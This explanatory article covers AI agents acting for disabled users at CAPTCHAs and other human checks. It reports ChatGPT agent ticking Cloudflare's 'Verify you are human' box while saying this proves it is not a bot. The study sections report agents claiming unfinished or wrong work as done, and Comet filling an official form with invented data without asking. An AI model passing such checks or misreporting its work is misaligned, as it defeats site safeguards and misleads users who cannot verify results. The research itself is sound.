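# When an assistive AI agent passes a human verification check for its user

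## What human checks ask, and what changes when an agent answers

A human check is any test a website uses to decide whether a visitor is a person. The oldest kind is the CAPTCHA ("Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart"), an automated test meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Sites put human checks in front of sign-up forms, ticket sales and booking pages to stop programs from sending spam, opening fake accounts or buying up the stock. Cloudflare, a content delivery network (CDN), serves and protects other people's websites. *The most-seen UI on the Internet?*, by Bacevicius, Foppa and Elmore of Cloudflare, reports that the company shows its checks 7.67 billion times a day, up from 2.14 billion in 2023.

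An assistive AI agent operates a browser for someone whose disability makes websites hard or impossible to use. It reads pages, clicks buttons and fills in forms, and it faces the same human verification checks as every other program.

### The July 2025 case

In late July 2025, Reddit user logkn posted two screenshots of ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had just launched. The agent was apparently using a link-conversion site. In the first screenshot, quoted by Futurism, it said it would click Cloudflare's "Verify you are human" box and explained, "This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot". In the second, it reported that the challenge had succeeded and moved on to the site's Convert button. PC Gamer's *'This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot'* highlighted the oddity of the agent passing the check just to get on with a different task.

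The evidence that ChatGPT could pass human verification checks was weaker than newspaper coverage suggested. The Independent's *ChatGPT can now pass the 'I'm not a robot' test* reported that ChatGPT could deceive online verification systems. In *Is ChatGPT Agent really fooling CAPTCHAs?*, the technology commentator Shelly Palmer complained that publications were repeating one Reddit post without testing it. He tried the agent on a couple of CAPTCHAs and it failed. Under the original post, PC Gamer found one user whose agent had refused to do a CAPTCHA and another who had asked for a new Discord server and was banned.

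The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, runs a monitor of AI incidents. Its entry on the case, *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns*, notes that nobody had independently verified the event or confirmed any harm, and so classes it as a "hazard" and not an "incident". The entry deserves only moderate weight because software wrote the text, a disclaimer separates it from the OECD's official views, and the labels are inconsistent (one outlet's story is labelled a hazard on 30 July and, under the same headline, an incident on 31 July). Still, it summarises the record fairly. The screenshots are probably genuine, since even Palmer thought the behaviour entirely plausible, and two failures on unnamed CAPTCHAs don't show that a different check would have stopped the agent.

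The screenshots don't show whether Cloudflare's system took the visitor for a person. Ticking the box is only a small part of such a check. Cloudflare describes Turnstile, its product of this type, as a series of background tests on the browser, with a box that appears only for some visitors, depending on how risky they look. The agent may have passed for a person, or Cloudflare may have recognised it and let it through. Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent's user-agent*, found evidence for the second explanation a week later, when the agent's requests carried a cryptographic signature naming chatgpt.com. The appearance of a box mildly favours the first, because Cloudflare's *Message Signatures are now part of our Verified Bots Program* (2025) had promised on 1 July that verified bots would face no challenge. This is an inference, however, and it is quite possible that Cloudflare recognised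 the agent.

OpenAI has since withdrawn the product and replaced it with a "cloud browser" inside ChatGPT Work. An early version of OpenAI's help page warned that a task may stop when a site presents a CAPTCHA. In MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, the reviewer had to intervene manually when a CAPTCHA appeared.

### The kinds of human check

To pass a puzzle, a visitor has to complete a task such as reading warped letters, picking out the traffic lights, or turning an animal the right way up. If the visitor has the skill to do it, the site infers that they are a person. The weakness of every puzzle is that it tests only the skill, so people who lack it fail and software that has acquired it passes.

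A hidden behavioural score requires no visible test. The site's page records how the visitor behaves, and a service turns that record into a number. Google's *reCAPTCHA v3* returns 1.0 for a visit that is very likely good and 0.0 for one that is very likely a bot, and the site decides how to respond. At a login page, Google suggests requiring a second proof of identity from low scorers. Newer systems collect more data. The Next Web's *The web is now mostly bots* describes Precursor, which Cloudflare launched in 2026 and which tracks mouse movement, scrolling, typing rhythm and clipboard use throughout a session. These systems measure how closely a visitor's behaviour matches the usual pattern, though many real people behave differently.

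A device check uses hardware from a known manufacturer to confirm that the phone or laptop is genuine. In a token scheme such as Privacy Pass, the browser passes a test once, receives a batch of tokens from an issuer, and later presents one at each site that asks. The site can confirm that the test took place but cannot link the token to earlier visits. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) puts the traffic in such tokens at billions a day, mostly for privacy relays, and warns that admitting only devices that pass a hardware check would shut out people with older ones. Neither method shows who or what is using the browser at the time of the visit.

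Proof of personhood is a credential that each person can obtain only once. The issuer confirms that the applicant is a real person who has not enrolled before. The holder can then show sites that an account belongs to a distinct person, ideally without revealing who. The best-known scheme, World, checks applicants by photographing their irises.

An identity document check requires a passport or driving licence, often with a live photograph of the face for comparison. It gives the site a name, so the site has someone it can pursue. Visitors also lose more privacy than in the other checks, which is a lot to give up just to read a page.

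### Four questions behind one box

A site operator who uses any of these checks may want to know whether a person is present, whether the visitor is one person rather than a single source behind many accounts or requests, whether a person authorised this particular act, or who is responsible if it goes wrong. When people operated their own browsers, establishing that a person was present roughly answered the other questions too. That person was probably a single customer, had probably meant to click, and would bear the consequences.

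| Kind of check | Is a person present? | One person, not many? | Did a person authorise this act? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle | Some evidence, if software can't do it | Only by making each attempt cost effort | No evidence | No evidence |
| Hidden score | Some evidence | Partly, when repetition looks odd | No evidence | No evidence |
| Device or token | No, only a genuine device or an earlier pass | Partly, if the issuer rations tokens | No evidence | No evidence about the visitor |
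| Proof of personhood | At enrolment, not necessarily now | Yes | No evidence | Nobody by name, if the credential is anonymous |
| Identity document | Only with a live photograph | Yes, if the site refuses duplicates | Not by itself | A named person |

The authorisation column is nearly empty. This gap was minor before, but it becomes important when the visitor is software acting on instructions.

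Suppose a blind woman asks her agent to book a doctor's appointment for any morning next week, then puts her phone away. The agent, working in a browser on a remote computer, finds a slot on Tuesday at nine, but it has to get past a "verify you are human" box before it can confirm the booking. The closest example in the developer's documentation, OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, is an appointment at the DMV, the American driver-licensing office, which the agent finds and prepares for the user's approval.

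When an agent answers a human check, no person is present at that browser. OpenAI advertises that a task keeps running after the user has closed the computer, so the user may be somewhere else. Whether a person is present can also change during a visit. Lee and Elmore point out in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that one session may pass from a human to an agent and back.

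A human check can be used to test whether a request is made on behalf of one person. Here it is, since one patient wants one appointment. But the clinic's server may have trouble determining that if her request arrives from the same network addresses as requests from the agent's other users.

The user authorised an appointment, but whether that covers Tuesday at nine, or the cancellation fee in the small print, depends on what she said and on whether the agent comes back to ask. OpenAI's product should ask before it confirms a booking. If it does, she is present to approve the booking but not when the agent ticks the box, which is roughly the reverse of what the check was designed for.

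She owes the fee if she doesn't turn up, but it is much less clear who is responsible if the agent ticks the wrong symptom on the form. Ticking the human verification box doesn't make that any clearer.

If her sister were at the keyboard instead, she would tick the box truthfully, and the clinic would know no more than before about whether the patient wanted the appointment. Nobody would mind. Human checks have always let people act for others, as long as the helper was human too. But a person's presence was only ever a stand-in, so a ticket tout who pays a roomful of workers to tick boxes also gets through, even though the answer to the second question is wrong every time.

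### The parties and what they want

When Cloudflare proposed in May 2025 that agents sign their requests, it named three actors: the user, the agent, and the "origin", meaning the site. At least two others, the agent's developer and the CDN, also help decide the outcome of a human check.

The user wants the appointment and would rather not disclose more about herself than a sighted patient has to. The agent has no stake of its own that matters here. Its response to the check depends on its instructions and on how its developer trained and restricted it, so the decision is really the developer's.

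Developers want their agents to finish tasks, so they need sites to let the agents in. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* gives site owners step-by-step instructions for admitting the browser's traffic. But OpenAI's *CAPTCHAs in ChatGPT* explains that the company also gives its own visitors game-like puzzles to limit bots and spam, so it can hardly argue that human checks are illegitimate in themselves.

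Sites use the same human check for different reasons. Cloudflare argues that owners want to know whether traffic is an attack, whether a crawler's load is worth the readers it sends back, and whether someone is gaming the adverts, rather than whether a visitor is human as such. By that standard, a clinic has little reason to object to an assistive agent, because its concerns are stopping people from hoarding slots and protecting patient records. A newspaper that lives on advertising does have reason to object, because an agent that fetches an article and summarises it leaves the adverts unseen.

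All sites that use these checks also want someone to hold responsible, which conflicts with the user's interest in anonymity. Cloudflare describes a trilemma in which access to the web can be any two of decentralised, anonymous and accountable, but not all three. Today's web is mostly decentralised and anonymous. A blocked visitor can return under a new name, so the site pays for more defences, and honest visitors face more of them.

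The CDN often makes the decision in practice. The Next Web reports that more than a fifth of web domains sit behind Cloudflare and that, by the company's count, bots now make roughly 57% of web requests. It also reports that from 15 September 2026, new sites on Cloudflare's network would by default block agents on pages that carry adverts. Cloudflare sells bot defences to sites and a remote browser for agents to use. Jin-Hee Lee writes in *The age of agents* that Cloudflare's own defences always score this browser as automated. The blind patient has no contract with Cloudflare, may never have heard of it, and has nobody there to complain to if one of its defaults keeps her out.

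### Who is "you"?

"Verify you are human" was a clear enough request when the person who wanted the page was also the one who clicked. When an agent clicks for the patient, "you" could refer to either of them. The tick is true if "you" means the patient, who is human and entitled to see her doctor on the same terms as anyone else, but false if it means the agent moving the pointer.

Cloudflare's own publications support both readings. Cloudflare documents Turnstile as a way to distinguish human visitors from automated traffic, and by that description an agent is what the check is meant to catch, whoever sent it. Yet Cloudflare also holds that there is "no meaningful difference" between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books them by hand. The second position is better for the patient and her single appointment. Concert tickets are an awkward example of it, because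 a person gets tired after a few orders and software can place thousands. A site that admits every agent no longer slows ticket touts, but one that refuses every agent turns away people with a good claim to be served.

When a site blocks its agent, OpenAI advises the user to try another website or open the page in an ordinary browser. This takes most people a minute. But the blind patient may have turned to an agent because the page, or the check in front of it, did not work for her there.

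## How human checks have shut out disabled people

Blind people read the web with a screen reader, software that turns the text on a screen into speech or Braille. For a photograph, it reads out the "alternative text", a short description that the site's developer has put in the page's code. The developer can't put the letters of a warped-text CAPTCHA in its alternative text, because any program could then read them and pass the test. A blind visitor therefore learns only that the page has a CAPTCHA.

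Websites tried to fix this by adding a recording of someone reading characters aloud. But software can recognise speech too, so the sites distorted the recordings and added background noise. This was already causing problems by July 2003, when Paul Festa of CNET News.com reported on the audio test at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (Sajka, White and Cooper, 2021), a draft from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes the web's technical standards, quotes the report's finding that the sound was "unintelligible to all four test subjects, all of whom had good hearing". Four people is a tiny sample, but they could all hear well, so the problem was the recording, and a blind person with equally good hearing had no reason to expect better.

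A recording is also harder to go back over than a picture, which a sighted visitor can study until the letters are clear. Sajka and colleagues found that few audio CAPTCHAs had a reliable replay button, let alone pause or rewind, and that asking to hear one again often brought up a new recording. Some sites let visitors download the file and play it in another program, but the page's time limit kept running. Listeners also had to guess whether to type "7" or "seven", and whether a half-heard word was part of the answer or part of the noise.

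*CAPTCHAs, CAPTCHAs everywhere* (2009), on the accessibility specialist Jim Thatcher's website, describes AOL's audio CAPTCHA. Its interface was about as good as the writer could imagine, but the recordings were so garbled that the task was still "nearly impossible". The writer accepted the security reason for the distortion but was convinced that sites distorted the sound much more than the pictures.

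### How often people failed

In *Evaluating Existing Audio CAPTCHAs and an Interface Optimized for Non-Visual Use* (2009), Bigham and Cavender remotely tested ten types of audio CAPTCHA from major sites, including Google, Facebook and PayPal, with 89 blind and 73 sighted people. The blind participants solved 43% of the CAPTCHAs on the first try, and the sighted participants did no better with the recordings.

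Part of the difficulty came from the controls. Designers had copied the layout of the visual test, with a play button in one place and an answer box in another. When a blind user pressed play and then moved to the box, the screen reader would announce the box over the recording. Bigham and Cavender built an interface that let people control the sound without leaving the answer box, and found in a second study that it raised blind participants' success rate by 59%. That is a relative gain, so a starting rate of 43% would rise to about 68%.

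The new interface worked with existing recordings, so sites could have gained much of this improvement without making the test easier for software. The remaining failures are harder to remove. Sajka and colleagues mention experiments with a test that let people identify a familiar object from either a picture or a sound. Screen reader users found it highly usable, but nobody had established how well it kept software out.

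A year later, Bursztein, Bethard and colleagues ran a much bigger test on the general public (*How good are humans at solving captchas a large scale evaluation*, 2010). They paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and an underground solving service to answer more than 318,000 CAPTCHAs from 21 schemes, eight of them audio. Image CAPTCHAs took 9.8 seconds on average and audio ones 28.4 seconds. The team had no answer key for most of the tests, so it gave each CAPTCHA to three people and counted how often all three agreed, since at least two must be wrong if all three answers differ. All three agreed on 71% of image CAPTCHAs and 31% of audio ones.

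Most of these workers were not disabled, and they had practice from being paid by the piece, so their results are weak evidence of how blind people fare. The results do show that audio CAPTCHAs were a bad test for everyone, not just for blind people. Sighted people, however, could use a visual CAPTCHA instead. Bursztein and colleagues also looked at a week of data from eBay, in which nearly 1% of about 14 million CAPTCHAs, or more than 100,000, went out as audio.

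Later tests may take longer. Sajka and colleagues cite Cloudflare's 2021 estimate that an average CAPTCHA takes 32 seconds. They suppose that disabled people who do pass need more time, though they had no reliable figures.

### The checkbox that was supposed to end this

W3C published the first edition of its note on CAPTCHAs in 2005, before reCAPTCHA existed. *Updated Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA Note Published*, Sajka's 2019 announcement of the second edition, described almost two years of research and three rounds of public review. By then the note had to cover hidden scores, tokens and biometrics as well as warped text. One reader replied that W3C had "again failed to discourage strongly this disgraceful practice", and called it insulting to tell users of assistive technology that they were not human.

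The 2021 W3C draft, which W3C labels a work in progress and does not endorse, calls traditional CAPTCHAs increasingly insecure and a continuing obstacle for disabled people, but it does not tell sites to give them up. Its editors think sites need some way to keep software out, and they had no ideal replacement to offer.

Version 2 of Google's reCAPTCHA replaced the warped text with a box marked "I'm not a robot", and Google's software assessed visitors mostly from data it collected in the background. People could tick the box with a keyboard and a screen reader, and Sajka and colleagues report that many regarded it as the most accessible CAPTCHA available. Later, visitors who navigated by keyboard, as many disabled people do, began to get a traditional puzzle instead. Their own trials on Google's demonstration page generally went well, but private browsing or blocked cookies apparently could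 bring the puzzle back.

Some of the people who then asked for the audio version got only a message beginning "Your computer or network may be sending automated queries". Google had a security reason to be wary of audio requests, since researchers at the University of Maryland had shown that software could pass its audio test 90% of the time. But refusing these requests left blind visitors with no test they could take, while sighted visitors on the same network could still try the pictures.

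Version 3 of reCAPTCHA, which Google released in late 2018, replaced the visible test with a hidden score. Sajka and colleagues welcomed this because it gave visitors no task that they might be unable to do. But they noted that when the score is ambiguous, the easiest option for a site is to bring back an old puzzle.

Many sites still use version 2. In September 2025, Luxembourg's public accessibility service scanned 821 public websites with a tool that recognises 13 brands of CAPTCHA. accessibilite.public.lu's *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025) reports that 101 of the sites had a CAPTCHA on at least one page. Of those 101, 98 used reCAPTCHA, and 53 used a version 2 test that asks visitors to recognise objects. The true number of inaccessible tests is probably higher, because the service found some by hand that its tool had missed. Only six of the 101 sites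 belonged to central government, so public bodies can evidently manage without a CAPTCHA.

### What screen reader users report

WebAIM, an accessibility group at Utah State University, has surveyed screen reader users since 2009. It asks them to pick the three worst problems from a list of common ones. *14 Most Problematic Items*, a page on desarrolloweb.dlsi.ua.es, reproduces the ranking from the fourth survey, in 2012, which put CAPTCHA second, behind Flash, an animation format that has since been discontinued. The accessibility blog Web Axe reported that in the seventh survey, in 2017, CAPTCHA "remains the most problematic item".

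WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #10 Results* covers 1,539 responses from December 2023 and January 2024. CAPTCHA again ranked first among the problems respondents reported, by what WebAIM calls a notable margin, ahead of menus that don't work as expected and links that make no sense. Respondents with disabilities were twice as likely to choose it as respondents without disabilities, some of whom use screen readers only to test websites.

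The sample was self-selected, and 58% of respondents rated their screen reader skills as advanced, so beginners may well have a harder time than the survey suggests. The ranking also measures how annoying CAPTCHAs are relative to other problems, not how often people fail them. The survey still defines a CAPTCHA as an image of text, so we can't tell how many respondents were thinking of a picture grid or a refused recording. Even so, CAPTCHA has ranked at or near the top across different samples for more than a decade, which self-selection alone doesn't easily explain.

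In the same survey, about two-thirds of respondents said they seldom or never contact a website about a barrier they have run into. A site operator therefore can't conclude much from having had no complaints about a CAPTCHA.

The winter 2023–24 ranking predates ChatGPT agent by more than a year. WebAIM's *Screen Reader User Survey #11* is more recent and covers who screen reader users are and how they use AI. It drew 1,780 responses in July and August 2026, again from anyone who chose to take part.

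### Other disabilities, and other languages

Offering both a picture and a recording helps people who are either blind or deaf, but someone who is both can use neither. Many deaf-blind people read with a Braille display, which needs the text that a CAPTCHA must withhold. In the 2023–24 survey, 5.3% of respondents reported being both blind and deaf or hard of hearing, and WebAIM put the figure at 6.5% in 2026. The problem was already public in 2009, when *Google Acquires reCAPTCHA*, an article on a disability lawyer's website, urged Google to recruit blind testers within sixty days and pointed out that many older people have lost some of both senses.

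Tests that require dragging a puzzle piece into place are hard for people with limited control of their hands. Hidden scores should suit these people better because they require no dragging, but accessibilite.public.lu warns that a score's definition of a "normal" user may leave out disabled people. A screen reader user generally works from the keyboard and produces no mouse movements to analyse. If the software treats that as a sign of automation, it shows the visitor a puzzle, and the people least able to solve puzzles see more of them. The reports about keyboard users and reCAPTCHA version 2 fit this pattern, although nobody outside Google can say how large the effect is.

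Some sites ask a simple question instead. In September 2025, MyGuichet, Luxembourg's portal for official business, was asking visitors for half of 10. A screen reader can read that out, but the arithmetic is an obstacle for someone with dyscalculia, a disability that affects arithmetic. Sajka and colleagues warn that logic puzzles in general shut out people with learning or cognitive disabilities. They consider distorted audio an especially poor choice for these people because it takes more mental effort than ordinary speech. They also object to any test that most people need several tries to pass, since repeated failure is hard on people with anxiety disorders.

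Telephone checks create other barriers. Many deaf people can't use an automated voice call, and someone without an accessible phone can't read a text message. Sajka and colleagues describe what happens when a blind person joins a Webex meeting by phone and a recorded voice tells them to press 1. They have to find the key by listening to the phone's own speech while the recording repeats through the same speaker.

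Language also excludes people who have no disability. Most text CAPTCHAs require knowledge of the Latin alphabet and a keyboard to type it on, and a reader of Arabic or Thai may lack either one. Bursztein and colleagues found that non-native English speakers were slower overall and made more mistakes on tests based on English. The W3C editors found very few audio tests in other languages, so a blind person who didn't speak English faced two barriers.

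### What the accessibility standard allows

The Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), also from W3C, are the main technical standard for accessible websites. They require a text alternative for every meaningful image, but make an exception for CAPTCHAs because a full text alternative would defeat the test. The site must instead provide text that identifies the image as a CAPTCHA and explains its purpose, and offer another form of the test that uses a different sense.

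A site that offers a picture and a recording meets both conditions, but a deaf-blind visitor still can't get in. It meets them even if the recording is as bad as Hotmail's was, because this rule requires an alternative but sets no pass rate for it. Meeting the exception is therefore weak evidence that disabled people can get through.

The exception is also narrower than some site owners assume. Sajka and colleagues stress that it covers only the content of the CAPTCHA, the letters or pictures, and that every other WCAG rule still applies to the buttons and error messages around it. Site owners usually rent the test from another company, which can leave them unable to fix those parts. *Accessibility barriers in reCAPTCHA v2*, a post on a Google Cloud forum (WebdevUTRGV, 2026), lists faults that manual testing kept finding, including status messages that relied on colour alone and errors that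 the code did not link to the field they concerned. The faults were inside a frame that Google controls, so the site's own developers could change only what was outside it. WebdevUTRGV asked whether Google regards these faults as acceptable under the CAPTCHA exception. Under the W3C editors' reading, they are not. The post comes from a single web team, but anyone with a screen reader can check the faults it describes.

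WCAG 2.2, from 2023, added a rule called Accessible Authentication (Minimum). A site may not require people to pass a "cognitive function test", such as remembering a password or solving a puzzle, to log in unless it also offers another way in or some help with the test. Letting a password manager fill in the password counts as help. A sum like MyGuichet's would break the rule if a login required it and offered neither.

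The rule has a large gap, however, because it permits tests of object recognition. A site may ask visitors to pick out the traffic lights if it also offers a non-visual alternative. This exception seems to exist more because picture grids are common than because of any evidence that people with cognitive disabilities find them easy. A stricter version of the rule, at WCAG's highest level, removes the exception, but few sites aim for that level. Both versions also cover only authentication, the steps by which someone proves that an account is theirs, so a puzzle in front of a contact form or a guest booking page appears to fall outside them.

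accessibilite.public.lu expected the next version of EN 301 549, the European accessibility standard, to adopt the minimum rule in 2026. A final draft of that version carries the date June 2026, according to Onsman (2026), in *Weekly Reading List 31 August 2026*.

### Registering as disabled

If no single test suits everyone, a site could excuse disabled people from testing. hCaptcha, a competitor of reCAPTCHA, has offered the best-known scheme of this kind. The user gives hCaptcha an email address, follows a link in the reply and receives a cookie, a small file in the browser that lets them skip the picture puzzle on sites that use hCaptcha. This spares a deaf-blind person a test that no redesign could make possible for them. But the browser must accept cookies from a company other than the site being visited, which many privacy settings forbid. The cookie also stays in the browser where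 the user signed up, so it doesn't help an agent that works in a browser on a remote computer.

The harder problem is deciding who qualifies for an exemption. An email address doesn't show that someone is disabled, so an operator who asks for nothing more has to limit how often people use the exemption, or spammers will sign up too. Asking for medical proof keeps out more spammers, but the operator then holds a register of disabled people, who have to identify themselves to fill in a form that everyone else can fill in anonymously.

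Sajka and colleagues report that disabled people and their organisations usually oppose such registers strongly because of privacy and stigma. They cite no survey for this, and a 2014 WebAIM survey offers some evidence against it. In that survey, 54% of screen reader users said they would be "very comfortable" with websites detecting their screen reader. Web Axe, which opposed the idea, called the result surprising.

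The two findings can be reconciled. A site that detects a screen reader might use that information to serve a better page, and the visitor doesn't have to apply for anything. To register for a CAPTCHA exemption, people must declare a disability to a company they may never have dealt with, and they get only the access that others get by ticking a box. Sajka and colleagues make an exception for services that people join by choice, such as Bookshare, an American library that requires proof of a print disability because copyright rules limit whom it may serve. Bookshare's members get books in return for disclosing their disability.

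According to accessibilite.public.lu, some blind people get past CAPTCHAs without using a register by asking AI language models to solve them. It reports a high success rate but gives no figure. Most screen reader users already use AI for related tasks. In WebAIM's 2026 survey, 60% used it to describe images and 41% to guide them through online tasks, while only 8% reported none of the uses listed.

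## How far agents now help disabled users

When an AI model describes an image or talks someone through a page, the person still has to do the clicking. An agent can do the clicking too, which some blind people have found a very big help. In *Holy Mary mother of everything!*, a thread on the AppleVis forum for blind users of Apple products, Stephen (2025) described spending six hours having ChatGPT agent build a website in Wix, a visual design tool. The agent wrote the text, placed the images and changed the fonts, and Stephen's spouse thought the result was perfect.

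One enthusiast's project is weak evidence of how often agents succeed. Researchers have begun to measure this, but mostly with people who are blind or have low vision. They know much less about how well agents work for people who can't control a mouse or who have a cognitive disability, though these people may have as much to gain.

### Three weeks with OLLA

In *Are We There Yet?*, Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026) gave eight blind people an agent to use on their own Windows computers for three weeks. Most agents show their progress only on the screen, so the team built OLLA, a program that lets a screen reader user start an agent with a keyboard shortcut, give it a command in ordinary words and get audio feedback after each action. At each step, OLLA sent GPT-5 a screenshot and a list of the controls on the screen, then carried out the action the model chose.

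The participants gave 1,258 commands in 12 desktop programs, including Word, Excel, Outlook and Zoom. The team later ran the same commands through four other models. Four people judged the results, counting a task as partly done if the agent got at least one necessary step right but didn't finish.

| Model | Completed | Partly done | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52.5% | 34.3% | 13.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.5% | 34.1% | 17.4% |
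| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 43.9% | 34.9% | 21.2% |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | 39.8% | 34.2% | 26.0% |
| Qwen3-VL | 37.9% | 33.3% | 28.8% |

GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet is small enough to be chance.

GPT-5 failed to complete 597 commands. In about a quarter of these, it tried to use a control that wasn't there, such as a "Protect Document" button on Word's Home tab (the button was under Review). In about a fifth, it missed an option inside another menu. When a user wanted a 15 by 15 table, for example, agents reached the limit of the small grid that Word shows first and didn't open the dialog for larger tables. In 17%, GPT-5 followed a familiar procedure that didn't match the screen, such as using Word's steps in OneNote. One agent wrongly reported that Word had no setting for custom margins.

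Other errors came late in the task. An agent would change the font to Arial but not change the size, or select the option to export a file as a PDF but never press Save. When GPT-5 completed only part of a task, it finished 68% of the steps on average. A sighted user can see at a glance what has changed, but a blind user has to check the document with a screen reader, so a half-finished task may take them more time than one the agent never started.

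The 52.5% success rate covers only the tasks people chose to attempt. Some participants kept the agent away from banking, passwords and personal documents, and some gave up on a type of task after the agent failed at it a few times. The success rate for everything they would have liked to delegate is therefore probably lower.

The models that Kodandaram and colleagues tested are no longer current. Their version of GPT-5 dates from August 2025. Since then, OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, Anthropic has released Claude Fable 5.2 and Google has released Gemini 4. These newer models would probably complete more of the 1,258 commands.

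Participants often wanted something short of full automation, so a better model would not by itself give them everything they wanted. In interviews they asked for an agent that would describe an unfamiliar window before they decided what to do, help when they were stuck halfway, or explain how a program was laid out so that they could manage alone next time. They were glad to hand over tedious work such as formatting, but they wanted a say in anything hard to undo. One participant said, "I want it to ask me before clicking something important."

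### With an agent and without

To judge how much an agent helps, we need to know how well the same person would do without it. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu, Natalie and colleagues, 2026) compares eight sighted people, eight blind or low-vision people, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same 60 everyday computer tasks. The sighted group completed 99% of the tasks, taking 92 seconds on average, while the blind and low-vision group completed about 85% and took 211 seconds. The agent completed 78% and took 325 seconds. A blind or low-vision person who delegated all of these tasks to the agent would typically have waited longer and had slightly fewer of them completed.

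A smaller comparison had the opposite result. Peng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Morae*, had four blind or low-vision people try six tasks each, both with an agent and with a screen reader alone. The participants completed 40% of the tasks with the agent and 25% without it, and the agent cut the average time from 217 seconds to 42.

The choice of tasks probably explains much of the difference. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues checked in advance that every task could be done with a keyboard. The four people in the smaller study brought their own requests, such as finding the cheapest hotel room in Boston for the following weekend. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time is a real help to someone who mostly can't manage alone, though a poor option for someone who can. The case for letting an agent past a human check is therefore strongest on the sites that are hardest to use without an agent.

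Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also tested the agent under the constraints of assistive technology. When it could use only the keyboard, with a screen reader running, its success rate fell to 42%. When they magnified the view to 150%, so that part of the desktop was always out of sight, the success rate fell to 28%.

These figures measure how the agent performed in a test, not the results that disabled users get. Someone who delegates a whole task can let the agent use the mouse and the full screen, so 78% is the relevant figure for them. The lower figures matter to people who want to share the work with the agent. A sighted user can watch the pointer, see a mistake coming and take over, but a screen reader user, who works from the keyboard, can't easily follow an agent that points and clicks. An agent that also worked from the keyboard would be easier to follow, but agents currently fail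 much more often when they work that way. Some of those failures may be fixable, since the agent in this test worked from screenshots and had no access to what the screen reader was announcing.

### Choices the user never knew about

Peng and colleagues first gave their four participants a browser agent to use for a week on ordinary websites. The participants gave it 576 tasks that were possible to do. It reported completing 484 of them, but had done only 189 of those correctly.

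Of the other 295, 113 were plain errors, such as adding the "cheapest" item to the basket without sorting by price. In the remaining 182, the request left something open and the agent decided it without asking. Sometimes the user had omitted a detail, such as the date of a flight, and the agent kept whatever the site had filled in. Sometimes several options fitted equally well. When one participant asked for the cheapest sparkling water, the agent picked one of several at the same price without mentioning the other flavours. The researchers went through about a dozen such tasks with the participants and reported that in 95% of cases the person hadn't realised there was a choice.

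Morae is designed to pause when the user has a choice to make. At each step, its model generates questions about the task, such as whether several items match the request or whether a date is missing, and answers them from what is on the page. If it finds an open choice, Morae gathers any details the user would need, then pauses and presents the options as form controls that a screen reader can read.

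The researchers compared Morae with OpenAI's Operator, the forerunner of ChatGPT agent, on 256 tasks, half of which called for a pause. Their overall scores were close, at 55.2% for Morae and 53.1% for Operator. Morae did better on the tasks that needed a pause (65.6% against 50.8%) but worse on those that didn't (44.8% against 55.5%), partly because it sometimes interrupted unnecessarily. Ten blind or low-vision people then tried both. They completed more tasks with Morae and made more choices that matched their preferences. All ten preferred it, although tasks took an average of 129 seconds with Morae and 87 with Operator. One participant would have been happy to let the agent continue alone and suggested letting users set how often it stops.

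A commercial agent still made choices without asking its user in 2026. Colazzo and Anzillotti (2026), in *"Zooming In" on Agentic Web Browsers as Assistive Technologies*, observed a computer engineer with low vision using Perplexity's Comet browser by voice in late May. On a public administration portal, Comet filled in a form with invented data without asking him to confirm it. Invented answers on an official form are more serious than a wrong choice of product, but this was one session with one person, so it can't show how common the problem is.

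### Work the user can't inspect

Comet also gave no audible sign that it was working. During one long delay, the engineer knew it hadn't stopped partly because he could make out a coloured animation on the screen, which someone with no sight would have missed.

Agents that run on a remote computer add another difficulty. Operator showed users its browser as a stream of pictures, which a screen reader can't read. Peng and colleagues found that participants thought Operator was easy to instruct but had trouble verifying the outcome themselves, so they had to trust it more.

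An agent's report of what it did is a poor substitute for seeing the result. One participant in the field study asked for a light purple slide background, a favourite colour from when they could still see. In the researchers' example, Operator attempted a purple background but applied light blue and reported that the job was done. A blind user could have given the presentation without knowing the colour was wrong.

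Blind people are used to guarding against this kind of error in their own work. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues noticed that their blind and low-vision participants waited for the screen reader to finish and repeated an action to make sure it had worked before they went on. The agents, however, tended to complete every intermediate step and then stop before the final "Save" or "Submit". In *Toward Independent Online Shopping of the Visually Impaired Through Voice-based Computer-Using Agent* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2026), 12 visually impaired Koreans who shopped with Operator by voice repeatedly asked it to double-check before it put anything in the basket. They still had no way to verify its answers, and they were wary of letting it handle payment.

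Morae plays a click when it presses a button and a typing noise when it fills in a field. These sounds help to some extent. The user can tell that something has happened, but not whether it was the right thing. Morae can also have a second model, from a different company, look at the finished page. This is better than relying on the model that did the work, but the user still has to trust a model's judgment.

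### What happens at a CAPTCHA

Researchers have hardly studied what happens when a disabled person's agent meets a human verification check. The OLLA, A11y-CUA, Morae and Comet studies report no case of a user or an agent stopped by a CAPTCHA. OLLA's trial excluded web applications. The A11y-CUA tasks included logging in to Target and adding a frying pan to a Walmart basket, but the paper doesn't mention whether either site presented a check.

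The Morae field study was the best opportunity to learn how often agents encounter human verification checks, since its participants used 40 different sites and services. The agent's standing instructions required it to hand CAPTCHAs and "I'm not a robot" boxes over to the user, but Peng and colleagues don't report any such handover. They attribute the agent's 92 unfinished tasks to complicated menus, fiddly actions such as dragging, and demanding requests. Either checks were rare on those sites or nobody counted them.

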